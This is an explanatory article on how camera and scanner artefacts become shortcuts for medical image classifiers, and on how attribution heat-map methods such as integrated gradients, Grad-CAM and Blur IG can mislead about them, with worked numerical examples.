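# Acquisition artefacts as shortcuts in medical image classifiers, and what attribution methods show about them

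## Acquisition artefacts and how a classifier comes to rely on them

A medical image classifier is a model trained to score images for a disease or some other label. It might, for instance, estimate how likely it is that a photograph of the back of the eye shows diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. An acquisition artefact is a feature of an image that comes from the device, its settings or the handling of the image rather than from the patient's body, such as an overexposed spot, a dark corner, lettering or electronic noise. If an artefact tends to appear with the disease in the training images, the classifier can learn to detect the artefact instead of the disease.

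Researchers often look for reliance on artefacts with an attribution method, which scores each pixel or region of an image by its contribution to one prediction. A heat map shows those scores, usually laid over the image.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) describes a case in which the heat map for a retinopathy classifier highlights an overexposed spot. Such a heat map can look the same under two different explanations. The classifier may be using the spot, in which case its score depends partly on the camera and may be wrong on images from another hospital. Or the spot may have no effect on the score, and the attribution method assigns high values to bright pixels more or less regardless of the classifier. The first explanation is a reason to retrain the classifier, and the second is a reason to use a different attribution method.

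### How a device marks an image

Overexposure removes detail from the brightest parts of an image because the sensor and file format can only record brightness up to a maximum. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 in each colour channel. Suppose four neighbouring points on the retina would read 240, 270, 320 and 700 if the scale had no upper limit. The file stores 240, 255, 255 and 255. This is called clipping or oversaturation, which here refers to excess brightness rather than vivid colour. The image no longer shows whatever vessel or lesion made the difference between 320 and 700, and later processing can't recover it. The clipped points form a flat patch at the maximum value. Red, green and blue clip separately, so the patch may also change colour before it turns white.

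Stray light reaches a retinal photograph by several routes. According to *Taking good retinal images for DR screening*, a practical guide for clinics, a brightly lit room can leave the centre over-exposed and the edges dark. The cornea can also reflect light back into the camera, a known problem with portable cameras that work without pupil-widening drops. The camera in *Glare-free retinal imaging using a portable light field fundus camera* is built to remove these reflections. The test photographs in *Retinal shadows of multisegment lenses in fundus imaging* have hot spots where the spectacle lens reflected the light. In *The Assessment of Retinal Image Quality Using a Non-Mydriatic Fundus Camera*, eyes with an implanted lens gave poorer photographs than the researchers had expected. They suspect reflections off the front of the implant, though they did not test this directly. People get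 these implants in cataract surgery, so if the researchers are right, a reflection may carry some information about the patient's age and medical history.

In skin images, the lesion itself can affect whether an artefact appears. A dermatoscope, the magnifier that dermatologists press against a mole, has a round lens, so a rectangular picture taken through it has dark corners unless someone zooms in or crops them away. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, point out that a large lesion may not fit in the frame once the camera zooms in far enough to remove the corners. When they collected images with dark corners from a public dataset with equal numbers of melanoma and other lesions, melanoma was so over-represented that they had to add 1,493 non-melanoma images to balance the classes. Their totals imply that about 2,060 of the images with dark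 corners showed melanoma and about 570 showed other lesions.

An X-ray operator narrows the beam with metal shutters, called a collimator, which leave a straight-edged border on the image. The border's width depends on the operator and on local habit. The operator also places a lead letter, R or L, beside the body to show which side is which, and software may print more text on the image. *Beyond Classification* (2026) includes image borders among the cues that can let a classifier score well without any real evidence of disease. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) cites a chest X-ray case in which the R and L markers were heavily correlated with the outcome.

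The manufacturer's own processing also leaves artefacts, which affect the whole image and are much harder to notice. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, observed that brands of retinal camera differ in sharpness and colour balance. Both matter for diagnosis. Edge sharpness, for example, helps to distinguish hard exudates, fatty deposits that are a sign of retinopathy, from drusen, another kind of deposit. A manufacturer's sharpening filter therefore alters a feature that the classifier legitimately needs.

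*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) imitates both sorts of artefact, using faint noise over the whole image for the effects of devices and scanning protocols, and small squares for things like hospital tags. Only the squares have a location that a heat map can mark, because the noise is in every pixel.

### What training rewards

Training starts with a large set of labelled images, where the label is usually a doctor's diagnosis. The classifier, in most of this work a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, gives each image a score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, so a healthy eye adds much more to the loss if it scores 0.9 than if it scores 0.1. An optimisation procedure changes these adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.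 Any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss can gain influence, whether it came from the patient or the camera, because no term in the standard loss depends on the pattern's source.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not indicate the disease, so it fails on data where that correlation is absent. The correlation often comes from a confounder, a factor such as the hospital that affects both the image's appearance and its label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcuts in these causal terms. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists reported shortcuts, including the site where a chest X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner and side markings.

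In an invented example, clinic A supplies 1,000 retinal images, 60% of them from diseased eyes, and its camera oversaturates half of them. Clinic B also supplies 1,000 images, of which 10% are from diseased eyes and 5% are oversaturated. Within each clinic, oversaturation is unrelated to disease.

| Images | Diseased | Healthy | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, oversaturated | 300 | 200 | 60% |
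| Clinic A, other | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Clinic B, oversaturated | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Clinic B, other | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| Both clinics, oversaturated | 305 | 245 | 55% |
| Both clinics, other | 395 | 1,055 | 27% |

The spot is unrelated to disease within either clinic, but when the two clinics' data are pooled, the disease rate is 55% with the spot and 27% without it. The clinic is the confounder, because clinic A has both sicker patients and worse exposure. The training set records only the resulting association between the spot and disease.

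A classifier that used only the spot would settle on scores of 0.55 and 0.27. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training does this by default, fitting the scores in each group to that group's own disease rate. They studied pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a chest drain. A drain is a treatment, not an acquisition artefact, but the arithmetic is the same. In their training data, 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 25% of the other cases.

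The researchers measured the effect with AUROC, the usual metric in this field. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On test images where every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did, their classifier reached 0.995. When the pairing was reversed, so that only the patients without a pneumothorax had drains, it fell to 0.226, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The test set held only 100 images, though the researchers repeated the training ten times and the results changed very little.

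The researchers then left the trained network unchanged and corrected its scores separately for patients with and without drains, so that the scores for both groups were based on the same disease rate. The AUROC was 0.73 on both kinds of test image. The network had therefore also learned something about the lungs, but the drain's effect on the scores had been overriding it. Classifiers can rely on a shortcut to different degrees, and can do so even when they have also learned features of the disease.

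The same effect appears in the figures for the two clinics if we assume that the look of the lesions does not depend on exposure. The odds of disease are 305 to 245 with a spot and 395 to 1,055 without, so a spot multiplies the odds by about 3.3. An eye with faint, doubtful lesions that would score 20% in a well-exposed photograph scores about 45% in an oversaturated one. The spot barely changes the score when the lesions are unmistakable.

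### Moving the camera

Now suppose camera A is used at a screening clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and it still oversaturates half its pictures. Among 1,000 patients, the spot appears in the pictures of 50 of the 100 with the disease and 450 of the 900 without it. The classifier that uses only the spot gives all 500 a score of 0.55. If the clinic refers everyone who scores above 0.5, it sends 450 healthy people to a specialist and misses half of the patients with the disease. The average score is 0.41, while the true rate of disease is 0.10.

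The developers would have had no warning of this, because the usual practice is to shuffle the images and hold some back as a test set. A random tenth of the pooled images has roughly the same proportions as the rest, so the spot predicts disease in the test set just as it did in training. The spot-only classifier has an AUROC of about 0.62 on such a test set, because 305 of 700 diseased images have a spot, against 245 of 1,300 healthy ones. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the images from clinic A, clinic B or the screening clinic taken separately, so its above-chance result on the pooled images comes entirely from the link between the spot and where the image was taken.

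The spot is not the best clue to whether an image came from camera A. A classifier that recognised camera A perfectly, for example by its colour processing, would reach about 0.77 on the pooled test set without using any medical information, and the spot would then add nothing. Cleaning up the overexposed patches may therefore not remove the shortcut, because the classifier may rely on some other trace of the same camera.

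Real collections have this shape. In the private data of Yang and colleagues, from more than 20 Chinese hospitals, about 32% of the training images from one camera brand showed retinopathy that needed referral. For a second brand it was 65%. Pool those and the brand predicts the diagnosis. (They did not pool them. They trained on the first brand only.)

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, deliberately created this kind of shortcut in ordinary photographs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, then trained classifiers to tell the animals apart. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.92 on test pictures with the same proportions, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. In another experiment, closer to a problem of exposure, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures.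 AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the label. Classifiers trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on both kinds of test in both experiments, so the classifier with the shortcut looks better when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

The usual remedy is an external test, which uses images from a hospital or device that supplied no training data. Splitting a public collection does not always provide one. For example, *BenchMD* (2023) reports that the training images of Messidor-2 all came from one model of Topcon camera, so any test set taken from them comes from the same camera model.

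A bad external result does not prove that the classifier used a shortcut. Yang and colleagues also trained on images from a single camera brand in EyePACS, a large public set, and measured agreement with the doctors' grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.88 on that brand and between 0.74 and 0.81 on four others. The brand could not have been a shortcut, because it was the same for every training image and so could not help predict the grade. Unfamiliar colour and sharpness are enough to explain a fall in agreement.

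Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained on retinal images from a Canon camera and tested on images from a Nikon. AUROC for haemorrhage dropped from 0.80 to 0.57, with wide margins of error, while AUROC for diabetic retinopathy did not drop (0.940 and 0.946). The Nikon also produced twice as many inadequate images, mostly because the wrong part of the eye was in the frame, and Tang says the data cannot fully separate the effect of the camera change from that of the inadequate images.

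### Four situations that look alike

In the two-clinic example, the artefact is correlated with the label and the classifier uses it. A heat map that highlights the artefact is therefore correct, and the classifier has a fault that will cause errors when the correlation disappears. But a bright patch on a heat map can have three other causes.

An artefact that looks like a lesion can mislead a classifier even if it is not correlated with the label. Early retinopathy shows up as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that appear as dots in a photograph. *Detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye images* (2015), written by the competitor who came fifth of almost 700 teams in that year's retinopathy grading contest, reports that camera artefacts can be black dots of the same size. It describes them as fairly common and hard to tell from microaneurysms without the picture of the patient's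 other eye, which shows the same marks. An attempt to let the network compare the two eyes at an early stage did not help much. Yang and colleagues mention dust that a classifier mistakes for a small haemorrhage when the colour balance shifts. In these cases the classifier has learned to detect a real sign of disease, but the artefact resembles that sign. Because dust is as likely to appear on a healthy patient's picture as on anyone else's, balancing the training data between hospitals would do little to prevent such errors.

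It is also possible for a classifier to use an artefact and be right to. A suppressor is a feature that says nothing about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in features that do. Suppose healthy retina reads 120 on the brightness scale, an exudate adds 40, and a strong flash adds 40 to the whole picture. A patch at 160 could be either. A look at some plain retina elsewhere settles it: if that reads 120 the patch is an exudate, and if it reads 160 the flash was strong. Flash strength is unrelated to disease in this example, yet a good classifier has to take it into account. Clark and colleagues make the general point that an optimal model must use suppressors where they exist. The heat map will mark plain retina, correctly, and a reader may well take that for a shortcut. Forcing the classifier to ignore the region would make it worse. (A clipped patch does this job badly, since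 255 gives only a minimum for how strong the light was.)

Finally, the heat map may mark an artefact that has no effect on the classifier's score. Covering the artefact without adding new marks would then leave the score unchanged. This is the second reading of the retinal photograph, and it is plausible because the heat maps in the watermark experiment strongly marked the watermark even for classifiers trained on images without watermarks. Researchers can often identify the scanner or hospital from a network's internal values, but as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes, that does not itself demonstrate reliance on a shortcut. The information may be present without affecting the score.

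## How attribution methods score pixels, and why bright pixels can score high

Every attribution method scores pixels by applying a formula to the classifier, and several common formulas include the pixel's own brightness as a factor. An overexposed spot can therefore score high on a heat map even if it has little influence on the diagnosis. In the examples below, brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a clipped pixel has the value 1.

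### Gradients

The plain gradient is one of the oldest ways to make a heat map. For each pixel, it measures how fast the classifier's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the calculation also used to train the network, gives this number for every pixel at once, so the map takes little compute.

A gradient measures how sensitive the label's score is to each pixel, which is not the same as whether the pixel is evidence for the label. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The gradients for "cat" highlight both animals, because removing the dog would also change the probability of "cat". The paper describes the result as close to an edge detector, which marks much the same outlines whichever label the user picks.

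Gradients also vanish where the network's output levels off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a tiny network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input alone raised the output from 0. Large networks behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots an image network's output as a picture fades in from black, and the score for the correct label climbs early and then hardly changes.

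Researchers call this levelling-off saturation. The term is easy to confuse with oversaturation, which is a property of the photograph rather than of the network's output. The output can level off on a correctly exposed picture and still be rising steeply on an overexposed one.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. This comes from linear models, where a coefficient times its input is exactly what that term adds to the output. For a given gradient, the score is proportional to brightness, so a pixel at 1.0 scores 2.5 times as much as one at 0.4. A black pixel, at 0, scores zero however much the classifier depends on it. Multiplying doesn't fix saturation, because a gradient of zero still gives a score of zero.

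### Fading in from a reference image

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to get around the flat regions. The user first picks a reference image, often all black. The method then makes a series of pictures that run in even steps from the reference to the real image, so with a black reference the patient's eye gradually brightens. It works out the gradient at every step, averages the gradients for each pixel, and multiplies the average by the difference between that pixel and the same pixel in the reference. In symbols, with F for the classifier's score, x for the image and r for the reference:

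scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i is the pixel's index, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real image. The integral is the average gradient along this path. Software approximates it with a finite number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to come within 5% of its value.

The pixel scores satisfy completeness, which means they sum to the classifier's score for the image minus its score for the reference. If an eye image scores 0.9 and the black image scores 0.1, the pixel scores sum to 0.8. Users can check the arithmetic this way, and if the sum is far off, they need more steps. A correct sum doesn't show that the method has divided the 0.8 usefully among the pixels.

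Integrated gradients gives a pixel, including one in an artefact, a score of exactly zero if the classifier's output does not depend on that pixel for any image. But a network's output usually depends at least slightly on almost every pixel, and the formula multiplies that slight dependence by the brightness difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, using a black image as the reference. The scores clustered on a few spots that looked like lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside. The researchers interpreted this pattern to mean that the network was responding to the lesion's boundary.

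### One picture, three references

To see how the reference affects attribution, suppose a classifier's score is the sum of all pixel values, each multiplied by 0.02. Nothing in this classifier is specific to overexposure or to any part of the eye. Because it is linear, its gradient is the same at every step, so a pixel's integrated gradient is 0.02 times its difference from the reference.

The picture has 100 pixels. Ten are clipped at 1.0 and would have been 0.7 with the correct exposure. The other 90 are normal, at 0.4. The classifier gives the picture a score of 0.92.

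| Reference image | Each clipped pixel | Each normal pixel | Sum over the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.92 |
| All white | 0 | −0.012 | −1.08 |
| The same eye, correctly exposed | 0.006 | 0 | 0.06 |

All three rows satisfy completeness, because the attributions in each row sum to 0.92 minus the baseline's score, which is 0 for the black image, 2.00 for the white image and 0.86 for the correctly exposed eye. Yet the heat maps would look quite different. The overexposed spot is the brightest part of the map when the baseline is black, but it disappears when the baseline is white, and the rest of the retina then seems to count against the disease.

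To interpret a heat map of this kind, the reader has to know what the method compared the picture with. With a black reference, a clipped pixel's 0.020 is the difference in the classifier's score between a white pixel and a black one, which no clinician needs to know. The useful comparison is with the same eye at the correct exposure, which shows that the excess light raised the score by 0.006 per pixel and 0.06 in total. That picture rarely exists, because software can't rebuild the clipped detail and someone would have had to take a second photograph from the same position with less light.

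### A correct score and a learned shortcut

The formula gives the 0.020 in the table, and blacking out one clipped pixel would lower the classifier's score by exactly that much. This does not show that the classifier has learned to detect overexposure. A comparison with two other classifiers shows why. Both treat pixels below 0.7 as this one does and differ from it only above that. The first counts anything brighter than 0.7 as 0.7. The second has learned to recognise clipping and adds an extra 0.10 to the score for each pixel at the maximum value.

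| Classifier | Clipped pixel against black | Clipped pixel against correct exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Responds equally at all brightness levels | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Stops responding at 0.7 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Adds extra for clipping | 0.120 | 0.106 |

A normal pixel scores 0.008 against black in all three cases, so every black-reference map has its highest values on the spot. Overexposure does not affect the classifier that stops responding at 0.7, but it strongly affects the one that has learned to respond to clipping. The spot contrasts more with the normal pixels in that last case, but a reader with a single heat map has no standard for how strong the contrast should be.

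Even the 0.106 would not prove there is a shortcut, because one picture's heat map does not show how clipping related to the label in the training data.

The path from the reference can also distort the scores. They depend on how the classifier behaves on the faded images along the path, and most of these look like nothing in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues simulated this with two-pixel images. They built functions that peak when both pixels have the middle value and fall sharply if either one changes, so both pixels matter equally at the peak. Away from the peak, the functions' values were random. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel a score of zero, purely because of those distant random values.

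*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes a related problem that arises when the reference lies far from the real data. The scores become little more than accumulated gradients scaled by the distance from the reference, and they look very similar for examples of both classes. For retinal photographs, that would mean a bright patch scores high in both healthy and diseased eyes.

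### Other references

Any single-colour reference tends to hide the parts of an image that match it and over-highlight the parts that differ (*GANMEX*, 2020). In one photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues use, a black reference leaves the middle of a black beetle unmarked and credits the bright background. In Xu and colleagues' photograph of a baboon, a black reference emphasises the light parts of the animal, while using a grey version of the photograph as the reference picks out its pink face and bottom.

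In medical images, a black reference favours bright features over dark ones. The dark corners that a dermatoscope leaves on a skin image are black or nearly black, so they would score about zero even if the classifier relied on nothing else. A white R or L on an X-ray has the largest possible difference from the reference. The same bias affects real signs of disease, favouring bright exudates in the eye over dark haemorrhages.

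It is also easy to use an unintended reference, because software often supplies a reference of zero and zero does not always mean black. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that read handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same values shifted to between −1 and 0, with an internal constant adjusted to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical weights and made identical predictions. Their plain gradients also matched, but their maps from gradient times input differed, as did their maps from integrated gradients with a zero reference. In the shifted data, zero was white. When the researchers used the darkest value in each data set as the reference, the integrated gradients maps agreed again. This fix works only for a uniform shift. When the researchers added a checkerboard to every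 image and cancelled it inside the network in the same way, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either reference.

One remedy is to run integrated gradients twice, once from a black reference and once from a white one, as Kapishnikov and colleagues do. They reason that a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1, so no brightness level has an advantage. This is true if only the size of the scores counts. In the linear example, the absolute values of the two scores add up to 0.020 for both the clipped pixel and the normal one. If the signs are kept, the clipped pixel still scores higher, with a total of 0.020 compared with −0.004 for the normal pixel.

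Random noise has an average brightness of 0.5, so over many noise images the clipped pixel in the linear example would average 0.010 and the normal pixel −0.002, and the spot would still stand out. A single noise image also adds speckle, because some of its pixels match the photograph by chance. A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to the original, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that it favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring. With a light blur, only the rim of a clipped patch would score. Xu and colleagues' method, Blur Integrated Gradients, follows a path of gradually sharper pictures instead of gradually brighter ones. Expected gradients averages over many references drawn from the training images, which are real pictures but have blood vessels in different places from this patient's.

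*MvBody* (2025), which predicts caesarean sections from three-dimensional body scans, still uses black reference images because they represent "absence of signal". But in medicine, a missing signal can be a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of manometry, which records pressure in the gullet. Missing muscle contractions show up as a dark area. A black reference matches that area, so the pixels there score almost zero even though they show the disease.

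Their alternative is a reference image in which the classifier detects no sign of the disease, that looks like a plausible medical image, and that stays close to the patient's own image. They produced such images with generative models that turn a diseased image into a healthy version. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses a simpler method for tissue slides, taking patches from non-tumour slides as the reference for a slide with a tumour.

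Geiger and colleagues measured how much of the total score fell outside the annotated disease, where less is better.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Average over training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Generated healthy version (autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |
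| Generated healthy version (diffusion model) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The healthy versions do best overall, but on chest X-rays the gain over a simple blur is small and at least 85% of the score still lies outside the annotation. This isn't necessarily an error in the method, because if a classifier used a hospital's lettering, a correct map would also put most of its score outside the disease. Geiger and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity in another test. They deleted all scores outside the annotation from a map, then removed pixels from the image in the order set by the edited map, expecting the classifier's confidence to drop quickly. It did not on any of the three data sets, and they could not tell whether the classifier was using other regions or the removal itself was disturbing it.

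A healthy reference can also hide artefacts. If the generative model removes the lesions but leaves the overexposed spot unchanged, the spot is the same in both images and scores exactly zero, even if the classifier depends heavily on it. Detecting that dependence requires a reference that keeps the lesions and corrects the exposure.

### Grad-CAM and its grid

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) scores the cells of a coarse grid instead of individual pixels. It works on a late layer of a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. By that layer, the network has reduced the image to many such grids, called channels, often 7 by 7 cells each for an input of 224 by 224 pixels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each cell.

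The method takes the gradient of the disease score with respect to every cell of a channel and averages those gradients into one weight for that channel. It multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and sets negative totals to zero. Then it enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, calls the result a "coarse localization map". Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that the maps' smooth, visually pleasing blobs are a side effect of the grid's low resolution.

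Each cell in a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, while a microaneurysm may be only a few pixels wide. One highlighted region can cover both an overexposed spot and a lesion beside it, without showing which one affected the classifier's score. Xu and colleagues judged the Grad-CAM map of a retina too coarse to explain a retinopathy grade. *No Masks Needed* (2025), which derives the outlines of structures from a classifier's attributions, dropped Grad-CAM for the same reason after early trials and used integrated gradients instead.

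Grad-CAM needs no reference image, and a pixel's brightness enters only through the network's response to it. The averaging step can still put a highlight in the wrong place. Suppose a channel has the value 5 in the cell with the spot and 2 in the cell with a lesion. The disease score does not respond to the channel at the spot, and its gradient at the lesion is 0.49. If the other 47 gradients are zero, the channel's weight is 0.49 divided by 49, or 0.01. The spot then gets 0.05 on the map and the lesion 0.02. (This can't happen in networks that simply average each channel over the grid just before a linear output, because the gradient is then the same in every cell.)

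### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the classifier's output and distributes it backwards through the network as relevance, one layer at a time. In the version Kindermans and colleagues describe, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input's value times its weight. If a unit has a relevance of 1.0 and two inputs of equal weight, a clipped pixel at 1.0 and a normal one at 0.4, the clipped pixel receives 0.71 and the normal pixel 0.29. A black pixel would receive nothing because its value is 0.

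Zero therefore acts as a reference even though the user never chooses one. In the experiment with the shifted digits, these maps changed, as did those from gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that this method can score pixels differently for two networks that give the same output for every possible image and differ only in how their layers arrange the calculation. Part of the map may then reflect that arrangement rather than how the network responds to images.

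### Switching regions on and off

LIME and SHAP can work using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. They divide the image into patches, hide some of them, and measure how the classifier's score changes. LIME does this for many random combinations of patches and fits a linear formula to the results, in which each patch's coefficient is its score. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. A patch's Shapley value is the change in the classifier's score when that patch appears, averaged over every order in which the patches could appear.

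Suppose the score is 0.1 with both a spot and a lesion hidden, 0.3 with only the spot visible, 0.6 with only the lesion visible, and 0.7 with both visible. The spot adds 0.2 if it appears first and 0.1 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The lesion's is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.6, the difference between 0.7 and 0.1, so completeness holds here as well.

SHAP and integrated gradients can still disagree. Take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with both starting at zero. When the inputs are 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it stays the smaller of the two as both increase from zero, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

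Averaging over orders helps when artefacts occur together. A camera might leave both a bright spot and a colour cast, either of which is enough to raise the score. Hiding only the spot then leaves the score unchanged. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe this problem for tests that remove one feature at a time in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* The Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two artefacts, because the spot comes before the cast in half of the orders.

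The 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 image have far too many possible orders to try them all, so in practice software groups pixels into patches and samples some of the combinations. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that when the image is divided into patches for LIME, this step may miss a faint artefact and put it in the same patch as the tissue around it.

Hiding a patch means filling it with something else, so this method also requires a choice of reference. Filling an overexposed spot with white changes nothing, and the spot scores zero. Filling it with black produces a big change in brightness and a dark, sharp-edged shape that never occurs in a real eye, and the classifier may react to the shape. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such mixtures of image and reference could create false highlights because they are unlike anything in training. They also note that LIME only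 samples images fairly similar to the original, and if the network is saturated for those images, an important region can still score close to zero.

### Artefacts with no location

None of these methods handles an artefact that covers the whole picture very well. In the linear example, suppose the camera brightens every pixel by 0.1. The clipped pixels stay at 1.0 and the normal ones go from 0.4 to 0.5. The classifier's score rises from 0.92 to 1.10, an increase of about a fifth that comes entirely from the camera. Against a black reference, each normal pixel now scores 0.010 instead of 0.008. The spot is still the brightest area on the map, and nothing on the map shows what caused the increase.

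Blur, electronic noise and a manufacturer's sharpening filter are similarly hard to identify in an attribution map because they affect the whole image. The gradient may be spread thinly over thousands of pixels. Grad-CAM may raise the scores of all its cells evenly, but the heat map usually hides this because software rescales the colours to the map's own highest value. Hiding one patch removes only the blur in that patch. The map often highlights lesions or vessels whose edges the blur has changed, which looks like sound medical reasoning.

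Zhou and colleagues judge a heat map by the share of its total score that falls on pixels the artefact altered. They test only artefacts that alter part of the image, because by this measure any heat map would get 100% if the artefact altered every pixel.

A missing artefact is hard to show for a similar reason. In the two-clinic example, a classifier can lower its score because a photograph has no overexposed spot. The correct highlight would then be an ordinary patch of retina where a spot might have been. Zhou and colleagues note that the absence of a watermark can likewise be good grounds for a prediction.

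## The oversaturated spot on a retinal photograph

The overexposed spot that Xu and colleagues describe lies on the optic disc, the pale round area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The disc is normally the brightest part of the retina, so it is one of the first places to clip when a photograph is overexposed. Retina specialists had graded the photograph as moderate diabetic retinopathy, and it shows hard exudates, haemorrhages and microaneurysms. The classifier was a retinopathy model from Google that used Inception-V4, a standard image network.

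The researchers made three heat maps of this photograph. The Grad-CAM map was too coarse to be useful. Integrated gradients, with random noise as the reference image, marked the hard exudates at the left and top of the picture but also the bright spot. Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), the researchers' own method, marked the lesions and not the spot. They attribute the spot to "brightness oversaturation" in the camera and call the highlight on it a misattribution. So they are reporting a fault in an attribution method and do not claim to have found a classifier that relies on overexposure.

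A second photograph showed proliferative retinopathy, the stage at which new blood vessels grow, in this case on the optic disc. Grad-CAM gave that region only negative scores, as if the new vessels were evidence against the disease. The other two methods marked the vessels correctly, but integrated gradients with noise references also marked many spots with no apparent clinical meaning.

Grad-CAM can take its grid from any convolutional layer, and its coarseness depends partly on which layer is used. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* tried every layer of three retinopathy classifiers before choosing which to use.

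### A path of blurs

Blur IG starts from a copy of the photograph so blurred that nothing is recognisable, then sharpens it in small steps. At each step it takes the gradient for every pixel and multiplies it by the amount that pixel changes in the step. A pixel's score is the sum of these products. In symbols, with z for the photograph, L for its blurred version and F for the classifier's score:

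L(x, y, α) = Σₘ Σₙ (1/πα) · e^(−(m² + n²)/α) · z(x − m, y − n)

score(x, y) = ∫ (∂F/∂L) × (∂L/∂α) dα, from α = ∞ down to α = 0

The first line is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Nearer pixels have more weight, and m and n are the horizontal and vertical distances. A larger α makes the blur wider, and α = 0 gives the original photograph. In practice, software starts from a copy blurred with a large finite α, and completeness still holds with that blurred copy as the reference.

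The user no longer has to choose a reference image. However, *IG2* (2024) objects that the blurred copy depends only on the photograph being explained, so it contains no information from the classifier or the training data about what the alternative would be.

The case for blurring comes from scale-space theory, which describes a signal at successive levels of detail. Its causality axiom requires that as the blur increases, a local peak in brightness never gets brighter and a local dip never gets darker. "Causality" here doesn't refer to whether a feature causes a prediction. Xu and colleagues interpret the axiom to mean that features can disappear along the path but new ones can't appear. They cite a proof that the Gaussian is the only blur that satisfies the axiom, treats all directions in the image alike, varies continuously with α, and makes two blurs in a row equivalent to one larger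 blur.

Noise references break this rule. Suppose three neighbouring pixels all have the value 0.4, and the noise image has 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 in the same places. Halfway along the path, the values are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.35, which creates a peak that the photograph didn't have. A retinopathy classifier has to detect tiny dots, so such specks could easily change its score. That might explain the meaningless spots on the second photograph. A black reference creates no new peaks, but it deepens existing dips.

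The axiom restricts only the pictures, so a network can still classify a blurred picture as something else. When Xu and colleagues tracked an ordinary object classifier's labels along the blur path for photographs of lemons, the last wrong label was most often "ping-pong ball". They consider such mistakes natural. On a tree of related word meanings, the last wrong label was on average 8.59 steps from the right one with blurring and 9.17 with noise, a difference that only just passed their significance test.

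### Why the two maps might differ

Blur IG's scores depend on brightness. The linear classifier from the previous section multiplies every pixel by 0.02, and the picture has ten clipped pixels at 1.0 and 90 normal ones at 0.4. If the blur ends in an even grey at the picture's average of 0.46, each clipped pixel scores 0.02 × 0.54, or 0.0108, and each normal pixel scores −0.0012. The spot stands out about as much as it did with noise references, where the average scores were 0.010 and −0.002.

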